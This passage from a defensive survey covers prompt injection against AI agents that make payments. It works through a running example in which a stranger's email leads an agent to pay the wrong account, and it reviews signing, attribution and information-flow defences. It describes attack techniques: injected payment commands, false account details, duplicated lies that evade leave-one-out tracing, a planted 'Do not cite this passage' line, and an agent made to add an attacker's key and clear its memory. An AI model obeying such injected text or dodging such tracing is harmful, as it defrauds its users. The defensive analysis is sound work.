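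A′ = A₁ ∩ A₂,  D′ = D₁ ∪ D₂,  C′ = the stricter of C₁ and C₂.

The new prompt can use a resource only if both policies allow it and neither denies it. Rajagopalan and Rao prove four theorems about chains of such prompts:

- Permissions never grow from one prompt to the next.
- A resource denied at one step stays denied at every later step.
- The chain cannot exceed a set length.
- No later prompt can reach a resource that the root prompt denies.

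The first two theorems hold because intersecting a set with another never adds anything to it, and a union keeps everything already in it. The limit on chain length holds because the verifier rejects longer chains. The last theorem is a special case of the second.

Suppose Ana's policy allows the agent to read her inbox and make payments of up to 1,000 euros each, but denies it access to her saved passwords. If the stranger's email asks for a password or a payment of 5,000 euros, the system refuses, however persuasive the email is. If the email asks for 480 euros, as in case A, the agent writes a new prompt, "pay 480 euros to X", which inherits permission to make payments of up to 1,000 euros. The system allows the payment, and every theorem still holds. The theorems limit what an injected agent can do, but they don't concern where its instructions came from.

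The signatures don't settle this either. The stranger's email has no valid signature, but it never reaches the payment tool. The tool receives the agent's own prompt, signed with the agent's key. In Rajagopalan and Rao's implementation, the agent's key signs the root prompt too, so even the record of Ana's request depends on the agent reporting it accurately.

The other half of the design protects the agent's stored history. After each tool call, the system calculates

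H(n+1) = SHA256( H(n) ∥ signature on the call ∥ result ),

where SHA256 is a standard hash function and ∥ means that one piece of data follows another. Every value depends on the whole history before it. If an attacker later inserts a line stating that the user is an administrator, the values no longer match. But if the same line is in an email that the agent opens, it enters the history as the genuine result of an authorised call. The chain then preserves the attacker's text as faithfully as everything else. That is useful to an investigator, who can be sure that the agent received the stranger's email before it made the payment.

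Rajagopalan and Rao report that their system detected 100% of attacks across six categories, with no false positives and an overhead of 1.8%. The paper shows one representative attack per category and leaves the full evaluation to appendices promised on acceptance. In four of the six examples, the attacker seeks passwords or credentials, and the policy in the worked scenarios denies access to credentials. The attacker asks for them outright, splits the file name into fragments, calls them "auth files", or reaches them through a series of innocent-looking searches. In the other two examples, the attacker inserts a false line into the history or reuses a prompt from an old session.

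The 100% figure is therefore good evidence that the system enforces written prohibitions. It is only weak evidence about case A, in which the attacker asks for something the policy allows. Rajagopalan and Rao write that their methods "do not verify intent or prevent misuse of legitimate permissions". As an optional extra, they have a language model score how far each operation has drifted from the root prompt. This might catch the second payment in case A. In case B, the agent makes a single payment of the right amount for the plumber's invoice, so there is little drift to detect.

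### Recording the user's words before the agent reads anything

*Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* (Sambrook and Sovio, 2026) begins with stolen keys. Agents often keep private keys in ordinary files, and an email injection stole the keys of OpenClaw, a widely used framework, in under five minutes. A hardware keystore is a chip that signs on request and never releases the key, but it will still sign whatever an injected agent sends it.

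The system therefore stores the user's exact prompt when a session begins, before the agent reads any outside material. Encryption ties the prompt to the session, and the agent cannot change the prompt afterwards. Storing the exact prompt also keeps a long-running agent's summaries of the conversation from being mistaken for the user's own words.

Sometimes the user knows in advance exactly what the agent should sign. A programmer might review a code change and ask the agent only to submit it. Before the agent starts, the programmer's software registers a hash of the change, using a command the agent cannot call. If the agent asks the keystore to sign anything else, a control program rejects the request in less than a millisecond without calling a model.

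If the programmer instead asks the agent to find and fix a bug, there is nothing to hash, because the fix does not exist yet. In that case, a second language model compares the stored prompt with a short description of the proposed signing, which includes the file's name and size but not its contents. If the second model does not block the request, the control program asks a person to approve it.

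On tasks from AgentDojo, the office-work benchmark, the complete system reduced the attack success rate from 18.1% to 0%. The baseline comes from 144 trials on three models that follow injected instructions. The second model alone was much weaker. It detected the substitution when the attacker's document had an unrelated name, but in all 60 trials it approved the agent's request to sign contract_v2_final_approved.txt in place of contract.txt. Sambrook and Sovio conclude that their guarantee comes from the hash where there is one, and otherwise from the person who approves.

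Ana's request, "pay the plumber's invoice", is more like the bug fix. The system could preserve her words exactly, but they do not contain an account number. If she knew that the order should be pay(P, 480), she could register its hash. The keystore would then refuse to sign any order to pay X, which would be secure because the agent would have nothing left to decide.

### What the bank can conclude from a signature

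Lampson, Abadi and colleagues developed a logic for this kind of question in *Authentication in Distributed Systems* (1992), when the intermediaries were workstations and file servers. The logic deals with principals, which are anything that can make a statement, including people, computers, programs and cryptographic keys. It uses these expressions:

- **A says s** means that principal A has made the statement s, or that one may treat A as having made it.
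- **A speaks for B** means that if A says something, one may conclude that B says it. A certificate for Ana's key, for example, allows her bank to treat the key as speaking for Ana.
- **B quoting A says s** means that B says that A says s.

The logic has no general rule for concluding "A says s" from "B says that A says s". If it did, anyone could commit Ana to anything by claiming she had said it.

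Suppose the bank receives the message "Ana asked for s", signed with the agent's key, where s is the order pay(X, 480). It can reason as follows:

1. The agent's key says that Ana says s, because the signature verifies.
2. The agent's key speaks for the agent, according to a certificate the bank trusts.
3. Therefore the agent says that Ana says s.
4. By definition, the agent quoting Ana says s.

To conclude anything more, the bank needs another premise, that the agent quoting Ana speaks for her. A delegation token supplies this premise for orders within its scope. Lampson and colleagues call the resulting principal "the agent for Ana", which distinguishes what the agent says on her behalf from what she says herself.

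The token establishes whose reports the bank may act on, but doesn't make those reports true. If the stranger's email has misled the agent, the bank goes through the same steps and reaches the same conclusion. The bank can be no more confident that Ana asked for s than it is in the agent's report. In 1992, the program doing the quoting was ordinary code, which an expert could inspect to check that it passed on requests faithfully. Inspecting a language model doesn't provide that assurance, and in the shopping tests by Louck and colleagues, some models acted on a merchant's false claim in most trials.

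Ana could also sign her request, "pay the plumber's invoice" (t), with her own key. The bank would then know that Ana says t. The logic allows it to conclude that Ana says s if she also says that t implies s, but she has never said that. The agent inferred that her request called for this particular transfer, so the bank again has only the agent's word for that.

In case A, Ana's signed request helps the bank a little. It mentions one invoice, but the bank has received two orders, so someone who read the request might notice the mismatch. A request to "pay whatever is due this month" would hide it. In case B, the transfer to X would be correct if X were the plumber's account, but that claim comes from the stranger, not from Ana. A signature from the plumber on the invoice would help if the agent or the bank already had the plumber's public key and required a signature for any change of account.

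| Signed evidence | What it establishes | pay(X, 480) in case A | pay(X, 480) in case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's signature on the order | The agent reports that Ana asked for it | Passes | Passes |
| The same, with a delegation token for payments up to 1,000 euros | Ana lets the agent give such orders for her | Passes | Passes |
| The same, with Ana's signature on "pay the plumber's invoice" | Ana made a request in those words | Passes unless someone notices the extra payment | Passes |
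| Ana's own signature on pay(P, 480), required for any payment | Ana asked for this exact transfer | Refused | Refused |

A delegation token that Ana has signed herself is still worth having, because its protections work however badly the model behaves. The bank can use it to confirm that she appointed this agent, refuse a payment above her limit, and detect any change to her instructions in transit. The stranger cannot forge such a token, nor can Ana credibly deny having signed hers.

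The signatures don't connect the payment to Ana's request, because they cover only the request and the order, while the model's choice depends on everything in its context. If an ordinary program had turned the request into the order, the bank could rerun it on the signed request and compare the results. To repeat an agent's choice, the bank would need the whole context, including the inbox. Even a perfect repetition would produce pay(X, 480) again, because the stranger's email would be among the inputs.

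### NIST's concept paper and the responses

In February 2026, NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, asked for public advice on a possible project on agent identity and authorisation. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* how to ensure "non-repudiation for agent actions and binding back to human authorization". They also ask how agents can log their actions and intent in a verifiable, tamper-proof way, though a log of an agent's stated intent would still be the agent's own report.

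The paper's questions about prompt injection cover which controls help prevent it and which limit the damage afterwards. The paper also lists the provenance of user prompts and data sources as an area of interest, to inform decisions about what an agent may do, but it has no separate question about provenance. The standards under consideration, such as OAuth and OpenID Connect, mostly concern who an agent is and what it may access.

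The project would focus on agents inside organisations, where the organisation has more control over them. The first phase excludes external agents from untrusted sources, though Booth and colleagues may take up public-facing and individual agents later. Ana's bank would probably have to wait, because it does not control the agent that sends it orders. The paper also excludes retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system looks up documents and adds them to a model's prompt.

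Comments closed on 2 April. SpruceID, a digital identity company, recommended cryptographically signed authorisation policies that different systems can check independently. It compared prompt injection to a presentation attack, in which someone shows a biometric sensor a fake, such as a photograph of another person's face. Project Navi proposed a design that treats the agent as untrusted and puts a hardened broker between it and the program that can act. With such a design, nobody has to rely on the agent's report of what the user asked.

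NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from August 2026 that draws on the comments, describes more basic failures. People give agents their own passwords, or run them under their own user accounts, so a service may be unable to tell the agent from the person. In the terms used for Ana's payment, the signer and the authoriser then look like the same person, even before anyone asks where the instruction came from. The post also warns that users who receive too many approval requests start to click "allow" without thinking, which weakens the accountability that approval was meant to provide. One reader replied that an agent can still drift from what the person originally intended when every identity is known and every authorisation is valid.

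A second post, Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026), followed on 27 October. According to NCCoE's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (SI stands for "super intelligence"), the centre has released a summary of the comments and now accepts feedback on a rolling basis. The page lists the project's status as "Soliciting Comments".

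## Can one find out which text caused an action?

Ana's bank can check which key signed the order to pay X, and perhaps what Ana asked for, but it can't tell how the agent got from her request to that order. One way to find out is to delete the stranger's email from the agent's context, run the model again, and see whether it still issues the payment. Several research groups have built defences and investigative tools on this idea.

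### Leave-one-out attribution

The simplest version removes one piece of the context at a time. Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, define the influence of a piece S on a tool call Y as

Δ_S(Y) = log P(Y | C) − log P(Y | C without S),

where C is the whole context and P(Y | C) is the probability that the model produces Y from it. A score of zero means that the piece made no difference. With natural logarithms, a score of 2.3 means that it made the call ten times as likely.

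The table gives invented numbers for the two payments in case A.

| Piece removed | Probability of pay(X, 480) | Influence of the piece | Probability of pay(P, 480) | Influence of the piece |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | – | 0.95 | – |
| Ana's request | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.02 | 3.86 |
| Plumber's invoice | 0.57 | 0.05 | 0.000001 | 13.76 |
| Stranger's email | 0.000001 | 13.30 | 0.95 | 0 |

The account number X appears only in the stranger's email, so without that email the model could only guess it. Ana's request hardly affects the payment to X, because the email contains an explicit instruction to make it. Kim and colleagues call this pattern a dominance shift. In their data from AgentDojo, the user's request usually had the most influence on sensitive actions when there was no attack, but in successful attacks one piece of untrusted text did.

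The plumber's invoice influences the honest payment far more than Ana's request does, because the account number P appears only in the invoice. A payment to an account named in an email depends on that email, whether the email is honest or not. The two payments differ more clearly in the score for Ana's request, which is 3.86 for the honest payment and 0.18 for the other. Even a low score does not prove an attack, since Kim and colleagues note that a model may also lose track of the user's request through incompetence.

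The difference disappears in case B, where the stranger only gives a false account number for the plumber. Ana did ask for a payment, so her request would score about as high for this payment as for the honest one.

### Two emails with the same lie

Suppose the stranger sends the false notice twice, from two addresses, and the agent pays X with probability 0.90. If an investigator deletes one email, the other remains and the probability falls only to 0.89. Each email therefore has an influence of log(0.90/0.89), or about 0.01. If the investigator deletes both, the probability falls almost to zero. Leave-one-out attribution would find that neither email had much influence, although together they caused the payment.

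In *TracLLM*, Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025) planted malicious text five times in each context and used several methods to select the five passages most responsible for the model's answer. Across six datasets, only 17% to 34% of the passages selected by leave-one-out were malicious.

A common remedy is the Shapley value, which comes from game theory. It averages what a text adds over every order in which one could add the texts to the context. Write v for the probability of paying X with a given set of emails. For the first of the two emails, the value is

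½[v(first) − v(none)] + ½[v(both) − v(second)] = ½(0.89 − 0) + ½(0.90 − 0.89) = 0.45.

The second email also gets 0.45, so both count as contributing to the action. The drawback is the amount of computation, since the number of possible sets doubles with each additional text and forty emails already give more than a trillion. In practice, researchers estimate the value from a random sample of orders.

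### Removing the commands: CausalArmor

CausalArmor, which Kim and colleagues built mostly at Google, applies leave-one-out attribution before a sensitive action runs:

1. The agent proposes a tool call. If the call only reads or searches, or if there is no untrusted text in the context, it runs at once.
2. For a sensitive call such as a payment, a smaller model calculates the call's probability with the full context, without the user's request, and without each tool result in turn. Commercial models often don't reveal these probabilities, which is why a substitute does the calculation.
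3. The software divides each score by the length of the call and flags any tool result that scores higher than the user's request. An adjustable margin can make the test stricter.
4. Another model rewrites the flagged text to remove instructions and keep relevant facts.
5. The software blanks out the agent's reasoning from the first flagged text onwards, and the agent chooses again.

The blanking matters because the agent may already have written down that it must carry out the attacker's step. Without the blanking, the average attack success rate rose from 0.29% to 1.75%.

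With the invented numbers, CausalArmor would flag the plumber's honest invoice as well as the stranger's email. The plumber would probably still get paid, because the rewriting keeps the account number. In case A the rewriting removes the stranger's command, but case B has no command to remove, and the false account number looks like a relevant fact.

Kim and colleagues tested three attack wordings on AgentDojo:

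| Agent's model | Tasks completed without an attack, before and after adding CausalArmor | Attack success rate before | Attack success rate after | Running time without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53.6%, 56.3% | 7.1% to 32.5% | 0.4% to 0.6% | 1.30 times as long |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 89.4%, 82.5% | 2.3% to 19.0% | 0% to 0.5% | 1.27 times as long |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 92.8%, 86.6% | 5.1% to 8.9% | 0% to 0.1% | 1.22 times as long |

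The two stronger models' usefulness on ordinary tasks fell by six or seven percentage points, a real drawback for a defence meant to leave legitimate tasks unaffected. A harder test used DoomArena, in which an attacking model reads the conversation and tailors its edits to a shop's product catalogue accordingly. CausalArmor cut the attack's success rate against Gemini 3 Pro from 88.9% to 3.7% in this test.

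Kim and colleagues also prove a bound on the risk over a task of T steps:

Pr(attack succeeds) ≤ T · M · exp(−(β + γ)).

M is the number of malicious actions available, β measures how strongly the model favours the right action once the untrusted text is removed, and γ is the further advantage the rewritten text gives to the right action. With ten steps, five malicious actions and β + γ = 10, the bound is about 0.2%. But the proof assumes that γ is positive, meaning that the rewritten text no longer favours the attacker's action, and this assumption fails if a false account number survives the rewriting.

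### Running the agent twice: AttriGuard

*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) rewords the untrusted text, whereas leave-one-out deletes it. Before each tool call, it runs the agent a second time on a weakened version of everything the agent's tools have returned. The rewording turns structured data into ordinary sentences and commands into reports, so a direct order to send a document becomes a neutral description of what the text recommends. A stricter setting also weakens any reasons the text gives for acting.

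The second run keeps the agent's record of past actions unchanged, so that the two runs don't differ for unrelated reasons. If both runs produce the same call, the software allows it. If they choose the same tool with different arguments, another model checks whether the original call fits the user's task. If the second run doesn't use the tool, the software blocks the call and warns the agent.

In case A, the agent would read in the second run that an email states that someone should pay X. Ana's request gives it no reason to do so, so it should not make the payment. In case B, the agent would read that the plumber's account has changed to X. It would probably pay X in both runs, and the payment would then pass the test.

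Running the agent once, on the weakened text alone, would take less computation. He and colleagues tried this with GPT-4.1-mini, and the share of tasks the agent completed when there was no attack fell from 70.6% to 61.8%, because rewording loses details that the tools need. So they use the weakened text only for checking.

On AgentDojo, AttriGuard reduced the average success rate of four fixed attacks from 16.9% to zero with Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 15.5% to zero with Llama 3.3 70B. Without an attack, the share of tasks completed rose from 57.6% to 67.4% with Gemini and fell from 59.8% to 54.4% with Llama. Tasks took roughly three times as long with the defense, for example 32 seconds instead of 11 with Gemini.

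He and colleagues then gave an attacker full knowledge of AttriGuard and 200 attempts at each of 61 test cases. The attacker succeeded in four cases on Gemini and six on Llama. The best of the rival defences they tested in this way failed in 29.5% of cases on Gemini and 24.6% on Llama. Every successful attack on AttriGuard made the agent visit a certain website. The attacker had replaced the command with a mention that more information was available there, so the agent visited the site in both runs.

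These results leave out some of the cases that matter most for payments. Before the tests, He and colleagues removed 62 of 944 attack cases, either because the attack involved no tool or because the user had let untrusted content decide the action. Ana nearly does this when she asks her agent to pay whatever account the plumber's email gives. He and colleagues acknowledge that causal attribution cannot verify whether content the user relies on like this is authentic.

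### Auditing each decision: ARGUS

*ARGUS* (2026) describes a defence that builds an influence-provenance graph as the agent works. The graph starts with just the system prompt and the user's prompt. The software then adds what the agent reads and does, and records how each item influenced later decisions. In Ana's case, such a graph should connect the second payment to the stranger's email even if the agent took the account number from her saved payees.

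The defence comes with AgentLure, a benchmark of 320 attacks in four kinds of work. The right action in each task depends on what the agent reads, as with Ana's invoice, and the attacker fits the planted text to the task. This is a more realistic test than a stray command in an unrelated document. According to *ARGUS*, the defence also held up against an attacker who knew exactly how it worked.

ARGUS assumes that users don't attack their own tasks, so it treats the user's prompt as benign. That assumption is sensible for a defence but less safe in a dispute over money, because a dishonest customer could plant an email in their own inbox and then claim to be its victim.

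### Tracing after an incident

An investigator starts with a bad action that has already happened. TracLLM makes the Shapley value practical to compute for this purpose. It divides the context into groups of texts, scores each group, keeps the five highest-scoring groups and splits each in half, repeating this until each group contains a single text. With five planted texts, 78% to 98% of the passages it identified were malicious, depending on the dataset. A trace took about 1.5 to 11 minutes.

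TracLLM can also find texts that affect a model's output only in combination. Wang and colleagues planted one sentence giving Bob's favourite phrase and another telling the model to answer with that phrase. A method that tests each text on its own found 14% of such texts, while TracLLM found 95%.

*AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) gets faster results by using a model's attention weights, which the model computes as it generates text and which indicate how much each earlier token contributes to the next one. The method averages the weights of the few most attended tokens in each text. On one dataset, 95% of the texts it identified were malicious, compared with 80% for TracLLM, and it took about ten seconds.

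Repeated lies are also hard to trace by attention, because the copies share it. If m tokens have identical internal representations, none of them can receive more than 1/m of the total attention. AttnTrace therefore scores many random samples of the context, some of which may contain only one copy of the lie.

Both tools look for the text that caused a single output. *AgentTracer* (Yao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs a whole chain of actions. In one of its examples, a planted instruction makes an agent register the attacker's access key on the user's code-hosting account and later clear its own memory. Those steps share no data and are mixed in with legitimate ones.

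AgentTracer starts from the suspicious action and goes back through the log to the latest user request. A language model reads the agent's recorded reasoning to work out which information led to each tool call. The software also lists what the user's request authorises, including steps the user didn't mention, such as opening a file before sending it. It marks every call whose action, target or conditions fall outside that list, then traces the marked calls backwards. If they lead to outside text, AgentTracer reports an injection and the log line where that text came in. Otherwise it treats the action as the agent's own mistake.

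AgentTracer could do better than the other methods on case B. Ana's request authorises taking the account number from the invoice but not from a separate email, so AgentTracer might mark the payment to X as having the wrong target. A forged invoice would be harder to catch.

| Tool | What an investigator needs | How the researchers knew the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| TracLLM | The context, the output, and the model's probabilities or many fresh runs of the model | They planted the malicious texts themselves |
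| AttnTrace | The context, the output, and a model that exposes its attention weights | They planted the malicious texts themselves |
| AgentTracer | A log of requests, reasoning, tool calls and results | They ran known attacks, kept the logs of those that succeeded and annotated them by hand |

Yao and colleagues hid their attack logs among 1,800 ordinary requests and 9,000 ordinary tool calls. AgentTracer found the exact line where the malicious text came in for 94.17% of 600 attacks. In a separate comparison on 100 attacks, it found the line in 94, while ARGUS and a general-purpose coding agent that just read the logs each found it in 70. This is a little unfair to ARGUS, which is mainly meant to stop attacks as they happen.

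### What a trace is worth as evidence

Allowing for sampling error, AgentTracer's accuracy on attacks like those in the test is between about 92% and 96%. But a bank doesn't know whether there was an attack at all, and Yao and colleagues used only successful attacks for the 94.17% figure. AgentTracer also wrongly marked 3.52% of 369 legitimate steps in logs without attacks. Yao and colleagues didn't run the full trace on those logs, so these results don't show how often it would wrongly identify a harmless email as the source of an attack.

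That missing rate could determine how useful a trace is. Suppose a bank receives 1,000 complaints about agents' payments, and planted text caused 100 of them. AgentTracer detected about 97% of attacks in the tests, so it should detect 97 of these. If it also wrongly attributed 5% (an invented figure) of the other 900 cases to outside text, it would add 45 false reports, and nearly a third of its reports would be wrong. Whether such a report is good enough also depends on who has the burden of proof.

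Agents go wrong without being attacked often enough to matter. In the logs without attacks, Yao and colleagues found that the agent had strayed from the user's request on its own in 25 of 394 steps. A tool that always identifies some passage as the cause is especially risky in such cases. TracLLM returns five passages by default, and when Wang and colleagues planted a single instruction, only 24% of the passages it returned were malicious.

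An attacker who knows the method can also prepare for it. If the stranger in case A sends the command twice and the agent opens the two emails separately, each copy might score close to zero. That is below even the 0.18 for Ana's request, so CausalArmor's default setting would flag neither. Kim and colleagues found that attacks spread over several steps still tended to depend on one decisive sentence, which their test caught, but they accept that an attacker could in theory spread the influence more thinly. They suggest testing groups of texts together. (Trust labels, which limit what could have influenced a call without estimating what did, avoid this particular weakness.)

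They also advise companies to keep the identity of the scoring model secret, since attackers could practise on a copy. This is a reasonable defence, but it makes the result harder to use as evidence because the other side in a dispute could not check it.

Even an honest investigator may be unable to repeat the experiment. In tests by He and colleagues, results occasionally differed between runs even though every setting that could be fixed was fixed. The researchers attributed this mainly to providers sending requests to different versions of a model or different machines. By the time a complaint reaches a court, the provider may have withdrawn the model. AttnTrace proposes using an open model such as Llama 3.1 8B when the original is unavailable, but the text that would have influenced Llama may be a poor guide to what influenced the original. In shopping tests by Louck and colleagues, models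 differed greatly in how often the same kind of false claim misled them.

An attacker can influence not only what an agent does but also its answer when asked why it acted. Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to name the texts behind an incorrect answer, and on one dataset 88% of those it named were malicious. The figure fell to 50% when the planted texts also contained the sentence "Do not cite this passage". AgentTracer relies on similar material, the agent's recorded reasoning, but checks it against the calls the agent made.

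Even a correct trace shows only that a text influenced an action. In 2024 Google's search assistant suggested putting glue in pizza sauce because its context included a joke from Reddit. A tracing tool can identify the joke as the cause, but the person who wrote it was not giving an instruction or planning to deceive anyone. The plumber's invoice influences the honest payment as much as the stranger's email influences the fraudulent one. To call someone the author of an action, an investigator also has to know what the text was meant to do and whether the user had agreed to rely on it. The investigator must also find out who wrote the text, because AgentTracer identifies only a line in a log, and the email on that line may have come from a colleague who forwarded it in good faith.

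### What to record at the time

Most of these experiments are impossible unless the agent's provider has kept the right records. For each signed action, a useful record would contain:

- the full context as the model received it, including the system prompt and the originals of anything the agent later summarised
- the source of each piece of text, with the tool call that fetched it and the time
- the exact version of the model and its settings
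- the agent's reasoning, including any part that a defence later blanks out
- every tool call the agent proposed, including those that the software blocked
- the probability of the signed call, if the model supplies it.

CausalArmor blanks out the reasoning to protect the agent, and Kim and colleagues warn that this makes faults harder to investigate. The provider can keep an untouched copy where the agent can't read it. The agent also shouldn't be able to delete the record, because the attacker in Yao and colleagues' example had the agent clear its memory.

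The provider could also run the causal test before the agent signs, while the same model is still available. AttriGuard already runs such a test by comparing the proposed call with a second run. If the provider stored both runs with the signed order, an investigator would not have to recreate them years later. Tripling the running time may be too much for every email an agent reads, but it is easier to justify for a payment.

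Since the provider may be a party to the dispute, the bank needs some assurance that nobody has rewritten the log. The provider could send the bank a hash of the record with each payment order. The bank would see Ana's emails only if she complained, and it could then use the hash to check that the record she or the provider produced had not changed since the agent signed.

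## Can trust labels keep untrusted text from choosing actions?

A trace works back from a payment to the text that caused it. An agent's software can also work forwards from the text. It can label every piece of text by how far to trust its source, carry the label along as the agent uses the text, and refuse a payment if untrusted text could have influenced it. Computer scientists call this approach information-flow control. It avoids having to estimate what the model would have done without a given email, but it relies on someone having labelled the email correctly.

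### Lattices and joins

Dorothy Denning set out the general theory in 1976. Every file or variable belongs to a security class, and A ⊑ B means information may flow from class A to class B. Any two classes have a join, written A ⊔ B, which is the lowest class that both may flow into. For example, if a program combines secret data with public data, the result is secret. A set of classes ordered in this way is called a lattice.

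Much of the early work was about keeping secrets. MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), written by Kenneth Biba, applied similar rules to integrity, to keep unreliable data out of things people rely on. Under one of Biba's policies, the low-water mark, a program may read anything, but its integrity level drops to that of the least trusted thing it has read. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) places several recent defences for AI agents in this tradition.

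The simplest integrity lattice has two labels, T for trusted and U for untrusted, with T ⊑ U. Trusted data may go anywhere, but untrusted data may go only where the policy allows it. The join of T and T is T, and any join that includes U is U. A more detailed label lists everyone who could have written the data, and the join of two such labels is the union of their lists.

Suppose Ana asks her agent to pay the plumber's invoice, and her inbox contains the invoice and the stranger's email.

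| Step | Label | Possible writers |
|---|---|---|
| Ana makes her request | T | Ana |
| The agent reads the plumber's invoice | T ⊔ U = U | Ana, plumber |
| The agent reads the stranger's email | U ⊔ U = U | Ana, plumber, stranger |
| The agent proposes pay(P, 480) | U | Ana, plumber, stranger |
| The agent proposes pay(X, 480) | U | Ana, plumber, stranger |

A model can draw on anything in its context, so whatever it produces gets the label of the whole context. If the policy requires T for payments, the software refuses both of these. It would refuse to pay the plumber even if the stranger had never written, because the invoice alone makes the context untrusted.

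### Noninterference

The strictest guarantee that labels can give is noninterference. For integrity, this means that trusted results don't depend on untrusted input. *Certification of Programs for Secure Information Flow*, a 1977 paper by Dorothy and Peter Denning, describes a check that can prove the corresponding guarantee for confidentiality, which is that a program's supposedly nonconfidential results don't depend on confidential input.

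Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, extend the definition to programs that call a language model, whose answers vary from run to run. Write t for the trusted input and u and u′ for two versions of the untrusted input. In its ideal form, noninterference requires that

Pr(trusted result = y | t, u) = Pr(trusted result = y | t, u′)

for every result y and every choice of t, u and u′. If payments count as trusted results, the stranger could rewrite the email in any way at all without changing the probability of any payment. Two copies of the same lie can defeat leave-one-out attribution, but they can't defeat noninterference, which covers every possible set of emails.

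### How FIDES handles Ana's request

A system that refuses all payments after reading an email is secure but not much use. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, present FIDES, a system from Microsoft that lets an agent do more under such rules. Its main technique is to keep untrusted text away from the model that chooses the actions. It could handle Ana's request as follows:

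1. **Labelling.** The agent fetches the emails, and the software labels each field. Mail servers can authenticate a sender's address, so that field might get T. The body gets U.
2. **Hiding.** Showing the body to the planning model would change the context from T to U. The software therefore stores the body in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name.
3. **Quarantined reading.** The planning model asks a second model, which has no tools, to find the account number and amount in the email. The software stores the answer in new variables, also labelled U.
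4. **Proposal.** The planning model proposes a payment using the names of those variables. It hasn't seen the account number.
5. **Policy check.** Ordinary code fills in the values, then compares the labels on the call and its arguments with the policy. The payment goes ahead only if it passes.

The call is now labeled T because the model chose it in a trusted context, while the account number is labeled U. A policy that checks only the call would allow the honest payment. It would also stop case A, since the planning model never reads the stranger's command. But it would not stop case B if the false notice led the quarantined model to return X. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that planted text can mislead the quarantined model, and they suggest requiring trusted arguments where necessary. That would stop case B but again block the payment to the plumber.

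Sometimes the planning model's next step depends on what is in a variable. The model can inspect the variable, but the context then takes on the variable's label. To limit the risk, it can query the quarantined model for an answer of a fixed type, such as true or false, or one item from a list. FIDES adds the type to the label, and a policy may accept an untrusted value if its type leaves little room for an attack, which is a form of endorsement.

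A choice among n options carries at most log₂ n bits of information. If the quarantined model must choose one of Ana's eight saved payees, the emails can contribute at most three bits, and the stranger cannot introduce account X. The stranger might still get the agent to pay the wrong one of the eight. Even one bit can lose Ana a lot of money if it decides whether the agent makes a large payment.

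### What FIDES achieved in tests

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office work, using OpenAI's GPT-4o. 152 attacks succeeded against an agent with no defence, 21 against FIDES with its policy checks switched off, and none against FIDES with the checks on.

In the FIDES tests, a field was marked as untrusted if any attack in AgentDojo used it. The result therefore shows how well FIDES works when the labels cover every route the attacker will take, and a company could not know those routes in advance. The tests also left out the typed answers, which most AgentDojo tasks did not need.

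The table shows the share of tasks each agent completed when there was no attack.

| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Labels and policy checks, nothing hidden | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with policy checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Hiding text recovered some of the lost usefulness, except in travel, where the policies allowed most actions anyway and GPT-4o had trouble using the variables. OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, raised the travel figure from 41% to 68%. A better model will not remove all the failures in banking, because many of those tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy is meant to prevent. Ana's request to pay whatever account the invoice gives is a task of this kind.

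### Labels on single arguments

In *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) consider a user who asks an agent to summarise a web page and email the summary to their boss. The page should determine the body of the email but not the recipient. A monitor that makes one decision for the whole call, based only on whether any argument is untrusted, cannot distinguish this email from one in which the page has also changed the recipient. It must block both or allow both, so it will either stop a legitimate email or let the page choose the recipient.

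Their system, PACT, therefore gives each argument a role. Recipients and account numbers are targets, for example, and the body of an email is content. Each value carries a set of origins O and a trust level τ. When the agent combines two values, the result has

O = O₁ ∪ O₂ and τ = min(τ₁, τ₂).

Before a tool runs, PACT compares each argument's origins and trust level with the requirements of its role. Ana's payment to P would fail because the account number is a target and came from an email. PACT allows exceptions, in which a trusted procedure certifies one value for one role. For example, the procedure might check whether the number is among Ana's saved payees. She could then pay a plumber she had used before, and the procedure would reject X. She could not pay a new plumber until she had saved the number.

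Costa and colleagues describe a FIDES policy that requires a trusted recipient but accepts an untrusted message, so Fan and colleagues aren't quite right to say that FIDES checks only whole calls. However, Costa and colleagues say the policies they tested did not check arguments.

On the three strongest of the five models that Fan and colleagues tested on AgentDojo, PACT blocked all 27 attacks. The agents completed 38.1% to 46.4% of users' tasks with PACT and 46.4% to 59.8% without a defence. But only one to three of the 27 attacks succeeded without a defence, so the test is a poor measure of how much security PACT adds.

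The test also depended on software that identified the roles and origins automatically. On 20 real tools, it got 87.1% of the roles and 77.4% of the origins right. Origins matter most when data passes through several tools. In a controlled test, security fell from 100% to 80% when the researchers stopped tracking origins from one step to the next, because untrusted text could pass through an intermediate tool and lose the record of where it came from.

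### Authority for the call itself

PACT doesn't cover attacks in which every argument is trusted. If the stranger's email tells the agent to pay last month's supplier again, the account number comes from Ana's saved payees and passes the check. Santos-Grueiro, who keeps separate records of influence for each field and for the decision to make the call, uses both records in a system called Context-to-Execution Integrity (CXI). It has two rules:

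- W ↛ X, unless W → D → X
- W ↛ call, unless W → D_call → call

W is text that an outsider could have written, and X is a protected field, such as an account number. D is a typed release, a value that trusted code has checked and approved for one field. For example, an agent fixing a bug might need a file path from an error log. A release would let that path fill the file field, but not the tool name or approval fields.

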